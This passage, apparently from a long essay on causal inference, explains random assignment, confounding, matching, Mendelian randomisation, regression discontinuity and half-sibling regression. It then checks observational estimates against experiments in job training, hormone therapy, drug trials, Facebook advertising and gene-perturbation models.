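A researcher who only records what happens will find that the tutored students average 65 and the others 80, so tutoring seems to cost 15 points. It actually raised the scores of the students who chose it by 10. But those students would have averaged only 55 without it, 25 points less than the others. The observed difference is the sum of the two:

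observed difference = effect on the treated + selection

−15 = 10 + (−25)

The selection term is the difference in *Y*(0) between the treated and the untreated. The researcher cannot calculate it because the 55 is not in the records. A larger sample would not help, since the observed difference would still be −15 with 6,000 students in the same proportions.

Now suppose the researcher draws three of the six names from a hat and tutors those students. Across the 20 possible draws, the difference between the groups ranges from −15 to 30 but averages exactly 7.5, the average effect on all six students. A single draw can therefore be far off. With 6,000 students, though, the difference will typically be within about 0.3 points of 7.5. Random assignment replaces the selection term with chance error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

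### Isolation and artificial conditions

Many experiments in physics and biology do without random assignment, because the experimenter can shut out other influences directly. Around 1860 Louis Pasteur boiled broth in flasks with long, bent necks. Air could reach the broth, but dust settled in the bend, and the broth stayed clear. When he tilted a flask until the broth touched the dust, microbes soon grew in the broth. Air and dust normally arrive together, so even a long record of spoiled broth in kitchens could not have shown which one caused the spoilage.

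Experimenters can also create conditions that they could not observe in nature. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about 4 degrees above absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance vanished. The lowest natural temperature recorded on Earth is about 184 degrees above absolute zero. Over the natural range, a metal's resistance falls as it cools, and measurements give no hint of a sudden drop to zero.

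### Where experiments fall short

A trial measures the effect on the people who took part, under the conditions of the trial. In the example, a school whose students all resembled Dev, Eva and Finn would gain 5 points from tutoring, although a perfectly conducted trial on the mixed group gave 7.5. The conditions may also change when a government expands a programme. In the 1980s Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to smaller or larger classes, and those in the smaller classes did better on tests. In 1996 California began paying its schools to reduce class sizes. The schools suddenly needed thousands more teachers and hired many without full qualifications. Evaluators could not establish that the programme had raised achievement.

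Using two columns of potential outcomes also assumes that one person's result does not depend on who else gets the treatment. Spillovers, peer effects and market-wide responses all violate this assumption, according to the online textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Methods*. A vaccine trial, for example, will understate the benefit of vaccination if vaccinated participants protect unvaccinated ones by not infecting them.

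Some trials would take too long. Black holes and their galaxies change over billions of years, and many cancers take decades to develop. Other trials would be unethical. No committee would let researchers assign teenagers to smoke a packet of cigarettes a day until they are 60, yet almost every scientist accepts that smoking causes lung cancer.

### Smoking and lung cancer

Deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. To find out why, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men of similar age who were in hospital for other reasons. They reported in 1950 that 2 of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. Later studies that followed large numbers of people over time found that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer roughly ten times as often as non-smokers.

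The best-known sceptic of the claim that smoking causes lung cancer was Ronald Fisher, who had done most to make random assignment standard in experiments. In 1957 and 1958 he argued that a person's genes might create both a liking for cigarettes and a susceptibility to lung cancer. He supported the link between genes and smoking with data on male twins in Germany. Smoking habits were distinctly different in 24% of 51 identical pairs and in 51% of 31 fraternal pairs, who share fewer genes. Fisher was a smoker and a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but his objection was logically sound, because nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke and a hidden common cause could have produced the correlation.

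Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied in 1959 by calculating how strong the hidden cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking does nothing, and that a hidden factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. If a share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers have the factor, the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₁) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₀)

This ratio rises with *k* but never exceeds *p*₁/*p*₀. If 50% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the factor, smokers cannot have more than five times the risk, even if nobody without the factor gets lung cancer. To explain a ninefold risk, the factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The ratio also never exceeds *k*, so the factor must multiply the risk by at least nine. In practice both numbers would have to be larger. If 90% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers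 had the factor, it would have to multiply the risk by about 19.

Cornfield's argument makes the vague possibility of confounding specific enough to check against what people know. It does not rule out such a factor, but nobody knew of a gene or habit that came close. Fisher's twin data showed that genes influence smoking, but they showed nothing like a ninefold difference in a factor that also causes cancer. His theory also did not explain the rise in deaths, because a population's genes barely change in 25 years. Some of that rise came from better diagnosis, but cigarettes had become far more popular over the same decades.

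The case against smoking also included experimental evidence. By 1953 Ernst Wynder and his colleagues had produced skin cancers in mice by painting them with tar from cigarette smoke. This intervention was on a different species and a different organ, but it showed that the tar could cause cancer, and studies of people had linked smoking to lung cancer.

Later genetic research found that Fisher was partly right. In 2008 three teams reported that a common variant on chromosome 15 was associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer. But each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%, far below the ninefold increase needed to explain the correlation under Cornfield's argument. In 2017 Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues reported a more direct test, using Nordic twin pairs in which only one twin had ever smoked. The smoker developed lung cancer at 5.4 times the rate of the other twin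 in identical pairs, and at 5.0 times the rate in fraternal pairs. If shared genes explained the correlation, the difference should have disappeared in identical twins.

### Matching galaxies

Comparing twins is an example of matching. Researchers pair each treated case with an untreated one that is similar in other respects, so that those respects cannot explain a difference in outcome. Identical twins match on every gene they inherited, including genes nobody has measured. Most studies have to match on a few recorded variables and assume that no unrecorded difference matters.

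Astronomers used matching well before they tried causal discovery. Jin and colleagues mention a 2001 study that paired star clusters of similar chemical composition to find out why only one cluster in each pair had a group of unusually hot stars. They also cite *A definitive merger-AGN connection at z~0 with CFIS* (Ellison, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2019), which examined whether collisions between galaxies feed their central black holes. A galaxy has an active nucleus when gas falling towards its central black hole gives off a great deal of radiation. A collision could drive gas inwards and start this process.

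Ellison and colleagues began with 1,124 galaxies whose visible light showed an active nucleus. They matched each one with the galaxy closest to it in stellar mass and redshift from a pool of about 68,000 inactive galaxies. They included redshift because the faint tails and shells left by a collision are harder to see in more distant galaxies. An astronomer then inspected every image without knowing which galaxies were active. The researchers repeated the process with 254 active galaxies they had identified by infrared light, which can reveal nuclei hidden by dust.

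| | Disturbed shape, active galaxies | Disturbed shape, matched inactive galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-light sample | 31% | 16% |
| Infrared sample | 59% | 26% |

A second astronomer put only about half of the galaxies in the same category as the first astronomer did, but found a similar excess among the active ones. The difference in their standards therefore does not explain the result, since each astronomer judged both groups by the same standard.

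Like Doll and Hill, Ellison and colleagues started from the outcome and looked back for the suspected cause, so their percentages do not show how likely a collision is to activate a nucleus. But active nuclei are rare enough in their catalogue that the odds ratio approximates how many times as common they are among disturbed galaxies as among undisturbed ones. The odds ratio calculated from the counts is about 2.3 for the visible-light sample and 4.0 for the infrared sample. By Cornfield's argument, a hidden factor that fully explained the infrared result would have to be about four times as common among disturbed galaxies as among undisturbed ones.

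One such factor might be a larger supply of gas, which the researchers did not match. Another is a crowded neighbourhood, where galaxies collide more often and might also differ in other ways. There is some evidence against crowding as the explanation. In the visible-light sample, 63 active and 64 inactive galaxies had a close companion but no sign of disturbance. If crowding alone activated nuclei, the active group should have had more of these galaxies too.

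### Genes as a natural lottery

Sometimes nature or an institution assigns a treatment almost at random. Grosz describes such natural experiments as an alternative when randomised trials are unethical or impractical, and notes that psychologists have rarely used them. Often, what is assigned this way only makes people more likely to receive the treatment, and statisticians call it an instrumental variable.

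In Mendelian randomisation, the instrument is a genetic variant. A parent who carries two versions of a gene passes on one or the other with equal probability, much as if someone had tossed a coin at conception. Suppose that each copy of a variant *G* changes an exposure *X* by *a*, and that *X* changes a disease measure *Y* by *b* per unit:

*X* = *aG* + other causes

*Y* = *bX* + other causes

The two sets of other causes may overlap, so the correlation between *X* and *Y* can mislead. But if the coin toss is unrelated to all of them, each copy of the variant changes *Y* by *ab* on average. Dividing by the change in *X* gives the effect:

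*b* = (change in *Y* per copy) / (change in *X* per copy)

Benjamin Voight and colleagues used this reasoning in 2012 to study HDL, often known as "good cholesterol". People with more of it in their blood have fewer heart attacks. About one person in 20 carries a variant that raises HDL cholesterol by 0.14 millimoles per litre. If HDL protected the heart as strongly as the correlation suggests, carriers should have had 13% lower odds of a heart attack, an odds ratio of 0.87. Among some 21,000 heart-attack patients and 95,000 other people, the odds ratio was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.11. Odds ratios multiply, so the formula uses their logarithms:

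ln(0.99) / 0.14 ≈ −0.07 per millimole per litre

The correlation had implied an effect of ln(0.87) / 0.14, or about −1.0. The effect of HDL thus appears much smaller than the correlation suggested, and may be zero. Trials of drugs that raise HDL have also mostly been disappointing.

The method requires that the variant affect the disease only through the exposure. If this variant also did harm another way, the harm could cancel a real benefit of HDL, just as cancelling effects can mislead the PC algorithm. Voight and colleagues checked that carriers had similar levels of other known risk factors, and they obtained a similar result with a score combining 14 variants. These checks cover only risk factors that somebody has thought of. Researchers also have to compare people of similar ancestry, because a variant may be more common in a population that has more heart disease for unrelated reasons.

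The formula uses only the small part of the variation in HDL that comes from the variant, which is why the study needed so many people. *Quasi-Experimental Methods* describes this trade-off as giving up information to gain credibility. A prediction algorithm would forecast heart attacks better because it would use all the variation, including the part that comes from diet, exercise and illness, but it would not show whether raising HDL prevents them.

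### Cut-offs and star clusters

Suppose a university gives a scholarship to everyone who scores at least 60 on a test. Students who score 59 are probably very similar to those who score 60, but only the second group receives the money. If their later earnings differ sharply, the scholarship is the likely reason. In this method, called regression discontinuity, researchers fit one line to the cases just below the cut-off and another to those just above it, and take the gap between the lines at the cut-off as the effect. They assume that everything else that affects earnings changes smoothly there. The assumption fails if students can choose their side, for example by persuading an examiner to add a mark.

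The disc of the Milky Way provides a comparable cut-off for star clusters. Many clusters have tilted orbits that pass through the disc. *Star Clusters in Evolving Galaxies* (2018) explains that each crossing briefly subjects a cluster to an intense pull that can strip stars from it. Comparing clusters that cross often with those that cross rarely would be misleading, because clusters on steeply tilted orbits cross less often but faster. Comparing clusters just before and just after a crossing largely avoids this problem, since the two groups should have similar orbits. Jin and colleagues report that Pasquato and Matsiuk used regression discontinuity in 2019 to measure the effect of disc crossings on clusters.

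This design also needs more than a list of clusters and their sizes. To work out when a cluster last crossed the disc, astronomers combine its position and velocity with a model of the galaxy's gravity. *Gravitational tidal effects on galactic open clusters* uses this method to estimate that the cluster NGC 2548 finished its last crossing about 40 million years ago. Selection could also distort the comparison, because if a crossing destroys the weakest clusters, the survivors will make the shock look gentler than it was.

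*Disruption of Hierarchical Clustering in the Vela OB2 Complex* (2021) applies the same method to a group of young stars around a shell of gas, which an exploding star may have created. The astronomers drew a straight line along the rim of the shell and compared the masses of stars on either side. At the line, the stars on the lower side were heavier by 0.32 ± 0.14 solar masses. If there were no real jump, one this large would arise by chance 1.8% of the time. When the astronomers moved the line 5 parsecs (about 16 light-years) up or down, the evidence of a jump weakened and the confidence intervals for the two sides overlapped.

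They took this as evidence that the explosion had affected star formation. But they had placed the line according to where the heavier young stars were, so a jump in mass there is partly a result of their choice, as if the university had set its pass mark after seeing which students later became rich. The line does seem to follow the edge of the gas, but a cut-off based on the gas alone would have been a better test. Even then, the explosion would be only one possible explanation, and nobody has found the remnant of the star.

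### Removing the telescope from the data

Half-sibling regression removes the influence of an unrecorded confounder when that confounder is the measuring instrument. Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues developed it for the Kepler space telescope, which monitored 150,000 stars for more than four years (*Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes*, 2015). A star appears slightly dimmer when a planet passes in front of it. For a planet like the Earth, the dip is less than 0.01%, lasts less than half a day and occurs once a year. If the telescope shifts by a hundredth of a pixel, the recorded brightness can change by as much or more.

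Let *Q* be the true brightness of a star, *N* the state of the telescope and *Y* the recorded brightness. The researchers assumed that the telescope's influence simply adds to the signal:

*Y* = *Q* + *f*(*N*)

They had no measurement of *N*, but the telescope also affected the readings *X* of other stars. They therefore predicted *Y* from *X* and subtracted the prediction:

estimate of *Q* = *Y* − (prediction of *Y* from *X*)

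The other stars carry no information about changes in this star's own brightness, so a prediction based on them can capture only its average brightness and the telescope's influence. If *X* contains enough information to determine *f*(*N*), subtracting the prediction leaves exactly *Q* minus its average. Suppose a star's reading falls by 0.30%, and the readings of the other stars predict a fall of 0.29%. A planet could have caused the remaining 0.01%. The method gets its name because *X* and *Y* share one parent, the telescope, but have different stars as their other parent.

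For each star, Schölkopf and colleagues used 4,000 pixels from about 150 other stars of similar brightness. All came from the same detector chip as the target star, because pixels on a chip share its errors, but were at least 20 pixels away so that the target's stray light could not reach them. On 1,000 stars, the corrected readings were generally less noisy than those from the standard Kepler software. In three examples with known planets, the corrected readings still showed the dips in brightness caused by the planets.

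The method also removed some of the stars' real variation. Two stars can brighten and fade at a similar rhythm by chance, and the regression then treats part of one star's signal as noise. This matters little for detecting planets, because the dips they cause in a star's light are rare and unlikely to coincide with dips in other stars. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that the researchers' work on Kepler's later data produced the first detection of the planet K2-18b. *The unpopular Package* (2021), which adapts the method to the newer TESS telescope, notes that it cannot remove every instrumental effect.

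Astronomers have since used half-sibling regression on direct images of planets, where the star's glare hides the planet. *Half-sibling regression meets exoplanet imaging* (2022) justifies adding the planet's signal and the glare in the formula on the grounds that photons from both add up in the detector. It also assumes that the instrument's noise does not depend on whether a particular pixel contains a planet, which is hard to doubt if you know how telescopes work.

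The brightness readings alone could not justify the method. If many stars really dimmed at the same moment as seen from Kepler, the readings would look like an instrument error, and the regression would remove the real dimming from the data. Astronomers attribute shared dips to the telescope because they know the stars are light-years apart and cannot affect one another.

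## Observational estimates checked against experiments

Economists, doctors, advertisers and biologists can sometimes check a causal estimate from passive data against an experiment, which astronomers can seldom do. In several studies, researchers have tried to reproduce an experimental result from data collected without random assignment.

### Job training

In the mid-1970s the National Supported Work demonstration, an American programme, provided up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, such as former drug addicts, former offenders and early school leavers. The evaluators studied about 6,600 people and randomly assigned roughly half of them to a control group. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe how the economist Robert LaLonde used this experiment in 1986 to test the statistical methods of his day. In the experiment,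 the training raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886.

LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys and tried to estimate the same effect:

| | Trained men | Current Population Survey | Panel Study of Income Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 297 | 15,922 | 2,490 |
| Average age | 25 | 33 | 35 |
| Married | 17% | 71% | 87% |
| Average earnings in 1975 | $3,070 | $13,650 | $19,060 |

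LaLonde tried seven regression methods, most of which adjusted for differences such as age, education or past earnings. The estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, as if the training had reduced the men's earnings. A method's fit to the data was a poor guide to whether its estimate was right. He warned that such evaluations "may contain large and unknown biases".

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba replied that better methods could succeed. They used only the 185 trained men for whom they also had earnings from 1974. For these men the experiment gives a larger effect, $1,794. But they earned $15,204 less in 1978 than the men in the Panel Study, which means that the selection term was about −$17,000:

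−15,204 = 1,794 + (−16,998)

A method has to remove 97% of this selection bias to come within $500 of the right answer. Dehejia and Wahba calculated each man's propensity score, the probability that someone with his age, schooling, past earnings and so on would be in the programme. They compared men with similar scores and discarded the survey men who were unlike any of the trained men. Their estimates came close to the experimental result.

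Imbens and Xu repeated the comparison with ten methods. When they used the Current Population Survey and kept only comparable men, the estimates centred on $1,911, the experimental figure for that sample. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) also reports estimates in the right range for this combination, from $1,100 to $2,400 across four methods.

But Imbens and Xu consider this combination of men and survey an outlier. In LaLonde's original sample, which lacks earnings from 1974, most of the modern estimates are still negative. When Imbens and Xu kept only comparable men from the Panel Study, the experimental effect was $306 and every estimate was negative, although with so few men the difference could be due to chance. Even the successful average is partly the result of errors cancelling out. Before Imbens and Xu discarded the unsuitable men,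 the estimated effects for different kinds of trainees ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment.

Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, in which researchers estimate an effect known to be zero. Training could not have changed what the men earned in 1975, before it began. The experimental data gave an effect near zero, but with the survey data every method gave a large negative one. The test required leaving 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, and including them may remove much of the bias. Still, someone without the experiment would have had good reason to distrust the 1978 estimates and could not have learned that some of them were about right.

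### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Between 1982 and 1992, annual prescriptions for hormone replacement therapy in the United States rose from 13.6 million to 31.7 million. Doctors prescribed it for menopausal symptoms, and observational studies suggested it also protected the heart. *Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease* (Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues, 1996) followed 59,337 American nurses for up to 16 years. After adjustment for known confounders, women who took oestrogen with progestin had 0.39 times the risk of major heart disease faced by women who took no hormones. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a 1998 pooled analysis of many such studies put the figure at 0.66.

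The Women's Health Initiative tested the combined therapy by randomly assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to the hormones or a placebo (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003, *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*). The organisers stopped the trial after an average of 5.2 years because the therapy's overall risks exceeded its benefits. Women in the hormone group developed heart disease at 1.24 times the rate of the placebo group, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.54. In the first year the ratio was 1.81.

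People often attribute the conflict to confounding, since women who chose hormones may have been healthier or richer than those who did not. But the two kinds of study also measured different things. The trial followed women from the day they were assigned to a treatment, whereas most observational studies compared women already taking hormones with women who never had.

In an invented example, 1,000 women start the therapy and 1,000 do not. Each group includes 100 vulnerable women, and in an ordinary year a fifth of the vulnerable women have a heart attack. The therapy triples their risk in the first year and has no effect after that.

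| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable women at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Heart attacks in the first year | 60 | 20 |
| Vulnerable women who have not had one | 40 | 80 |
| Heart attacks in the second year | 8 | 16 |

A study that begins in the second year of therapy and enrols only women who have not had a heart attack will find half as many heart attacks among users as among non-users. The therapy will seem to protect the heart even though it prevented no heart attacks. *Point*, a contribution to a debate among epidemiologists, says that most current users in the observational studies were already past the dangerous early period when the studies began.

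Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzed the nurses' records as a series of trials. In each, they compared eligible women who had just started the combined therapy with eligible women who had not, and followed both groups from that point. They kept each woman in her original group even if she later stopped or started the therapy, as the analysts of the real trial had done.

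| | Ratio of heart disease rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses, original analysis | 0.39 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Nurses, first two years after starting | 1.42 | 0.92 to 2.20 |
| Nurses, entire follow-up | 0.96 | 0.78 to 1.18 |
| Randomised trial, first year | 1.81 | 1.09 to 3.01 |
| Randomised trial, entire follow-up | 1.24 | 1.00 to 1.54 |

The apparent protection disappeared, although the women came from the same study. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause. The trial's participants were 63 on average. Among nurses who started treatment within ten years of menopause, the ratio was 0.84, against 1.12 for the others, but the confidence intervals are wide and the evidence that the two groups differ is weak.

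Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005), in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, could make a particularly good comparison because the Women's Health Initiative had run a trial and also followed 53,054 women without assigning them a treatment. After adjustment for age alone, the hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39–48% lower among these women than in the trial. When the researchers also adjusted for confounders and the time since each woman had started hormone therapy, the two sets of results were similar, apart from some remaining difference for stroke. Confounding and timing therefore both seem to have contributed to the original gap.

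Trials and observational studies of hormone therapy still give some conflicting results. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies published between 2000 and 2019. The observational studies still showed a 21% lower risk of heart attack among users. Both kinds of study found more blood clots among users, 70% more in the trials and 32% more in the observational studies. The women in the trials were older and had more illnesses, so some of the difference in results may come from a real difference in how the therapy affected the two groups.

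### Thirty-two drug trials

One famous failure cannot show how often observational studies go wrong. Researchers in the RCT-DUPLICATE project, funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, used insurance records to try to reproduce the findings of 32 randomised drug trials. Wang and Schneeweiss published the results in 2023 in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*.

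For each trial, the researchers wrote down who could take part, which treatments it compared, what outcome it measured and for how long. They looked for equivalents in the insurance records and checked that there were enough patients. They publicly registered a plan before looking at how the patients on each drug had fared. They then matched people who had just started the drug with people who had just started the alternative, using more than 100 characteristics. Nobody takes a placebo in ordinary care, so for placebo trials they replaced the placebo with a drug they expected to have no effect on the outcome.

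The correlation between the trial results and the database results was 0.82. In 66% of cases, the database estimate fell within the trial's confidence interval. The researchers later divided the trials by how closely they had copied each trial's design. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 closest copies and 0.53 for the other 16.

A few of the results show what the adjustment achieved. A ratio below 1 means that the new drug did better than the alternative.

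| Trial | Subject | Trial's result | Database, before matching | Database, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

In LEADER and HORIZON-PFT, matching removed most of the error. In SAVOR-TIMI, the database analysis replaced the placebo with a class of older, much cheaper drugs. Patients who took these probably differed in income from those who took the drug being tested, and insurance records do not capture income well. In IMPACT, the trial and the database showed opposite effects, both statistically significant. Patients who entered that trial had to give up their usual treatment, which may itself have made some of them worse. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of starting the new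 drug and stopping an old one, while the insurance records did not include the effect of stopping.

*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* examined this idea for 29 of the trials. According to a summary by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, the analysis traced a substantial share of the disagreement to three features: treatment that began in hospital, patients who had to stop an earlier treatment, and drugs that took a long time to work. On this reading, many of the database studies correctly answered a slightly different question. That may be so, but almost any disagreement could be explained this way afterwards. Wang and Schneeweiss say that differences in design, chance and confounding are hard to separate, and they created the category of close copies only after the main analysis.

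Individual estimates can also be far off even when the correlation is high. The average difference between the paired results was almost zero, but 95% of the individual differences were expected to fall between −0.38 and 0.39 on a logarithmic scale. Since *e*^0.39 is about 1.5, a database estimate could easily be too high or too low by a third, and occasionally by more. In EINSTEIN PE, a trial of a treatment for blood clots in the lungs, the ratio was 1.12, but the database estimate was 0.67. Some of this spread comes from chance in the trials. But many of the drugs changed the risk by only 10–20%, so an error of a third could easily make a useful drug look harmful.

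Broader collections show similar results. Wang and colleagues reviewed 106 pairs of trials and emulations, mostly of drugs, and found a correlation between their results of 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the emulation copied the trial most closely. Their sample overlaps with RCT-DUPLICATE but also includes surgery, medical devices and records from many other sources. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* examined 29 earlier reviews and found little difference on average between observational studies and trials, but the researchers classed the difference as extreme in 43% of the comparisons.

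### Advertising on Facebook

Insurance records contain little about a patient's income or habits, so richer data might solve the problem. Facebook provided an unusually good test. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments from late 2019 and early 2020, with more than 5,000 recorded features for each user. The typical experiment included about 7.3 million people.

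In each experiment, Facebook randomly chose a control group that could not see the campaign's ads. Gordon and colleagues first used this group to calculate the lift, the percentage by which the ads increased visits or purchases among the people who saw them. They then ignored the control group, as if the advertiser had run an ordinary campaign. On average, about a quarter of the remaining users had not seen the ads, and they compared these users with those who had.

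The comparison used two methods, propensity score matching of users and double machine learning. Double machine learning uses one model to predict who will see an ad and another to predict who will buy, then combines the predictions so that small errors in either have little effect on the estimate. Both methods used predictions from deep neural networks.

| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
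|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

If the people who saw an ad would have made 100 purchases without it, the median lifts for purchases imply that the ad led to 5 more purchases according to the experiment, 24 according to double machine learning and 64 according to matching. With millions of users, chance can explain very little of the difference between these estimates, and adding more users of the same kind would not remove the bias.

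The bias arises because Facebook doesn't show ads at random. Whenever there is space for an ad, advertisers compete for it in an automatic auction. The result depends partly on Facebook's estimate of how likely the user is to respond. People who are about to buy something are therefore more likely to see an ad for it. People who spend more time online also see more ads and buy more things online.

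Gordon and colleagues describe the failure as "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'". Facebook's computers make each choice using information about that moment's auction, which the company does not normally keep for later analysis. The 5,000 features included Facebook's own estimates of how likely users were to respond, but even these were not enough to reconstruct the choices. The researchers cite a 2021 study in which an observational method did recover the experimental result. In that study, the experimenter had built the advertiser's bidding system and could therefore record its bids.

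The Facebook comparison is strong evidence that a very large and detailed data set is not enough, but it is not strong evidence against observational methods in general. The missing records would have helped more than thousands of additional facts about the users. The observational estimates also came closer to the experimental results for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, many of whom might have bought anyway.

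### Predicting the effect of switching genes off

Biologists have measured the activity of thousands of genes in each of tens of millions of individual cells. Several teams have trained large neural networks, known as foundation models, on these measurements. They hoped that the networks would learn how genes influence one another and could then predict the effect of switching a gene off. Experimenters can check these predictions by switching off genes in living cells and measuring the result.

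One way to predict the effect of switching off a gene is to set its activity to zero in the model's input and see how the predicted activity of the other genes changes. This resembles an intervention, but the model may handle the zero as an observation. A gene that is active in liver cells may be silent in neurons. With its activity set to zero, the model may therefore predict a cell that looks more like a neuron, although switching off the gene would not turn a liver cell into one. The atlas contains the same ambiguity as the log of the two indicator lights, but with thousands of variables.

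The first results from specialised deep-learning models were encouraging. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that a model trained on gene-switching experiments was better than the alternatives at predicting the effects of genes it had not seen switched. The GEARS researchers tested it on two sets of experiments, covering 1,543 genes in one type of cell and 1,092 in another. The simple alternatives included one that assumed switching off a gene changes nothing and one that estimated a network of influences between genes and passed the effect along it.

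Later researchers compared the models with methods that were just as simple but harder to beat. *Systema*, a framework for evaluating such predictions, predicts that altering any new gene will give the average of all the cells in which experimenters had altered some gene. For two genes altered at once, it averages the results of altering each one alone, so if a third gene's activity was 40 in one experiment and 60 in the other, it predicts 50. On ten data sets, these averages did about as well as three deep-learning models, including GEARS and the foundation model scGPT.

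Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. None of the seven predicted the effects of altering one or two genes better than the simple methods did. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, also found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models.

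How accurate a prediction appears depends on how it is scored. Suppose that switching off almost any important gene slows a cell's growth, which lowers the activity of a hundred growth genes. A model that always predicts this drop will agree well with most experiments, even if it cannot distinguish one gene from another. The same model will do badly if the score counts only the effects specific to each gene. The simple averages may therefore do well on some measures because they capture the shared effect, which is of little use to a biologist looking for a drug target.

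*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, reports that many comparisons favour simple linear methods but that several recent ones have found measures on which foundation models do better. It concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* covers a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a stimulus already tested on others. On four data sets, a method without a neural network did at least as well as the deep-learning models.

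These tests do not directly compare passive data with experiments, because the simple averages come from experiments and researchers often train the foundation models further on experimental results before testing them. They suggest that the millions of undisturbed cells have so far added little to a much smaller number of experiments. The atlases might still contain useful causal information that current models fail to extract. Some researchers now rely on experiments from the start. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, for example, describes a model that combines the results of many different experiments to predict the results of new ones.

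### When the estimates agree

Observational estimates come closest to experimental ones when the groups are similar before adjustment. People who start different drugs for the same illness are usually more like each other than like people who take nothing. In RE-LY, a trial of treatments to prevent blood clots, the ratio was 0.66. The insurance records gave 0.67 even before matching, and 0.73 after. By contrast, the men in LaLonde's surveys were very different from the trainees, since most of them would never have considered the training programme.

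It also helps to know why some people got the treatment and others did not. Imbens and Xu reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that researchers had used to study how the size of a prize affects later earnings. The winners of large prizes differed from the others, perhaps because they had bought more tickets or were more willing to answer the survey. But the lottery itself was random, and the survey included six years of earnings from before the win. The data passed the placebo tests that the job-training data had failed. There was no experiment to check the final estimate against, but it rests on a much better understanding of who was treated and why.

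More detailed records can help if they contain the relevant information. Wang and colleagues found that emulations agreed better with trials when they used disease registries or combined several sources than when they used insurance claims alone. Agreement was worse when the emulation and the trial studied different kinds of people. In two emulations based on records of American veterans, 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the original trial, and the results differed significantly.

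Researchers without an experiment for comparison can check some of these conditions, but only imperfectly. Besides the main outcomes, Wang and Schneeweiss examined 35 outcomes for which they already knew roughly what to expect. Six results were not as expected, which can be a sign of bias, but five of the six corresponding emulations agreed well with their trials. A placebo test can also miss confounding, because it reveals only confounders that also affect the placebo outcome.

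### Predictions made before the experiment

In most of these comparisons, the analysts knew the experimental result before they began. Someone who knows the right answer may keep revising an analysis until it gives that answer, even without intending to mislead. Researchers may also be less likely to publish an emulation that fails. Hernán et al. and Prentice et al. both reanalysed the hormone data after the trial had shown that something was wrong. Their explanations are convincing because early harm appeared in the trial too, but before 2002 few people had thought to analyse the data that way.

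Wang and colleagues state that every emulation in their review came after the trial it copied was published, and that only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. They contrast their results with an earlier analysis by Lars Hemkens and colleagues, which included only observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Across 16 comparisons, those studies greatly overestimated the benefits of treatment, and their mortality ratios differed from the trials' by about 31% on average. However, the older studies were not designed to copy a trial, so the emulators' knowledge of the trial results is not the only possible reason for the difference between the two reviews.

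The best remedy is to publish the observational estimate before the trial result is known. Wang and Schneeweiss have begun to do this for seven trials, and two of the trials had finished by 2023. For CAROLINA, which compared two diabetes drugs, they predicted a ratio of 0.91 and the trial result was 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, which compared the heart risks of two prostate cancer drugs, they predicted 1.35 and the result was 1.28. Both predictions met all the criteria for agreement, but PRONOUNCE was an easy test because its confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79. A prediction that one drug greatly reduced the risk, or that it doubled the risk, would also have fallen inside that interval.

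## What astronomy takes from the laboratory

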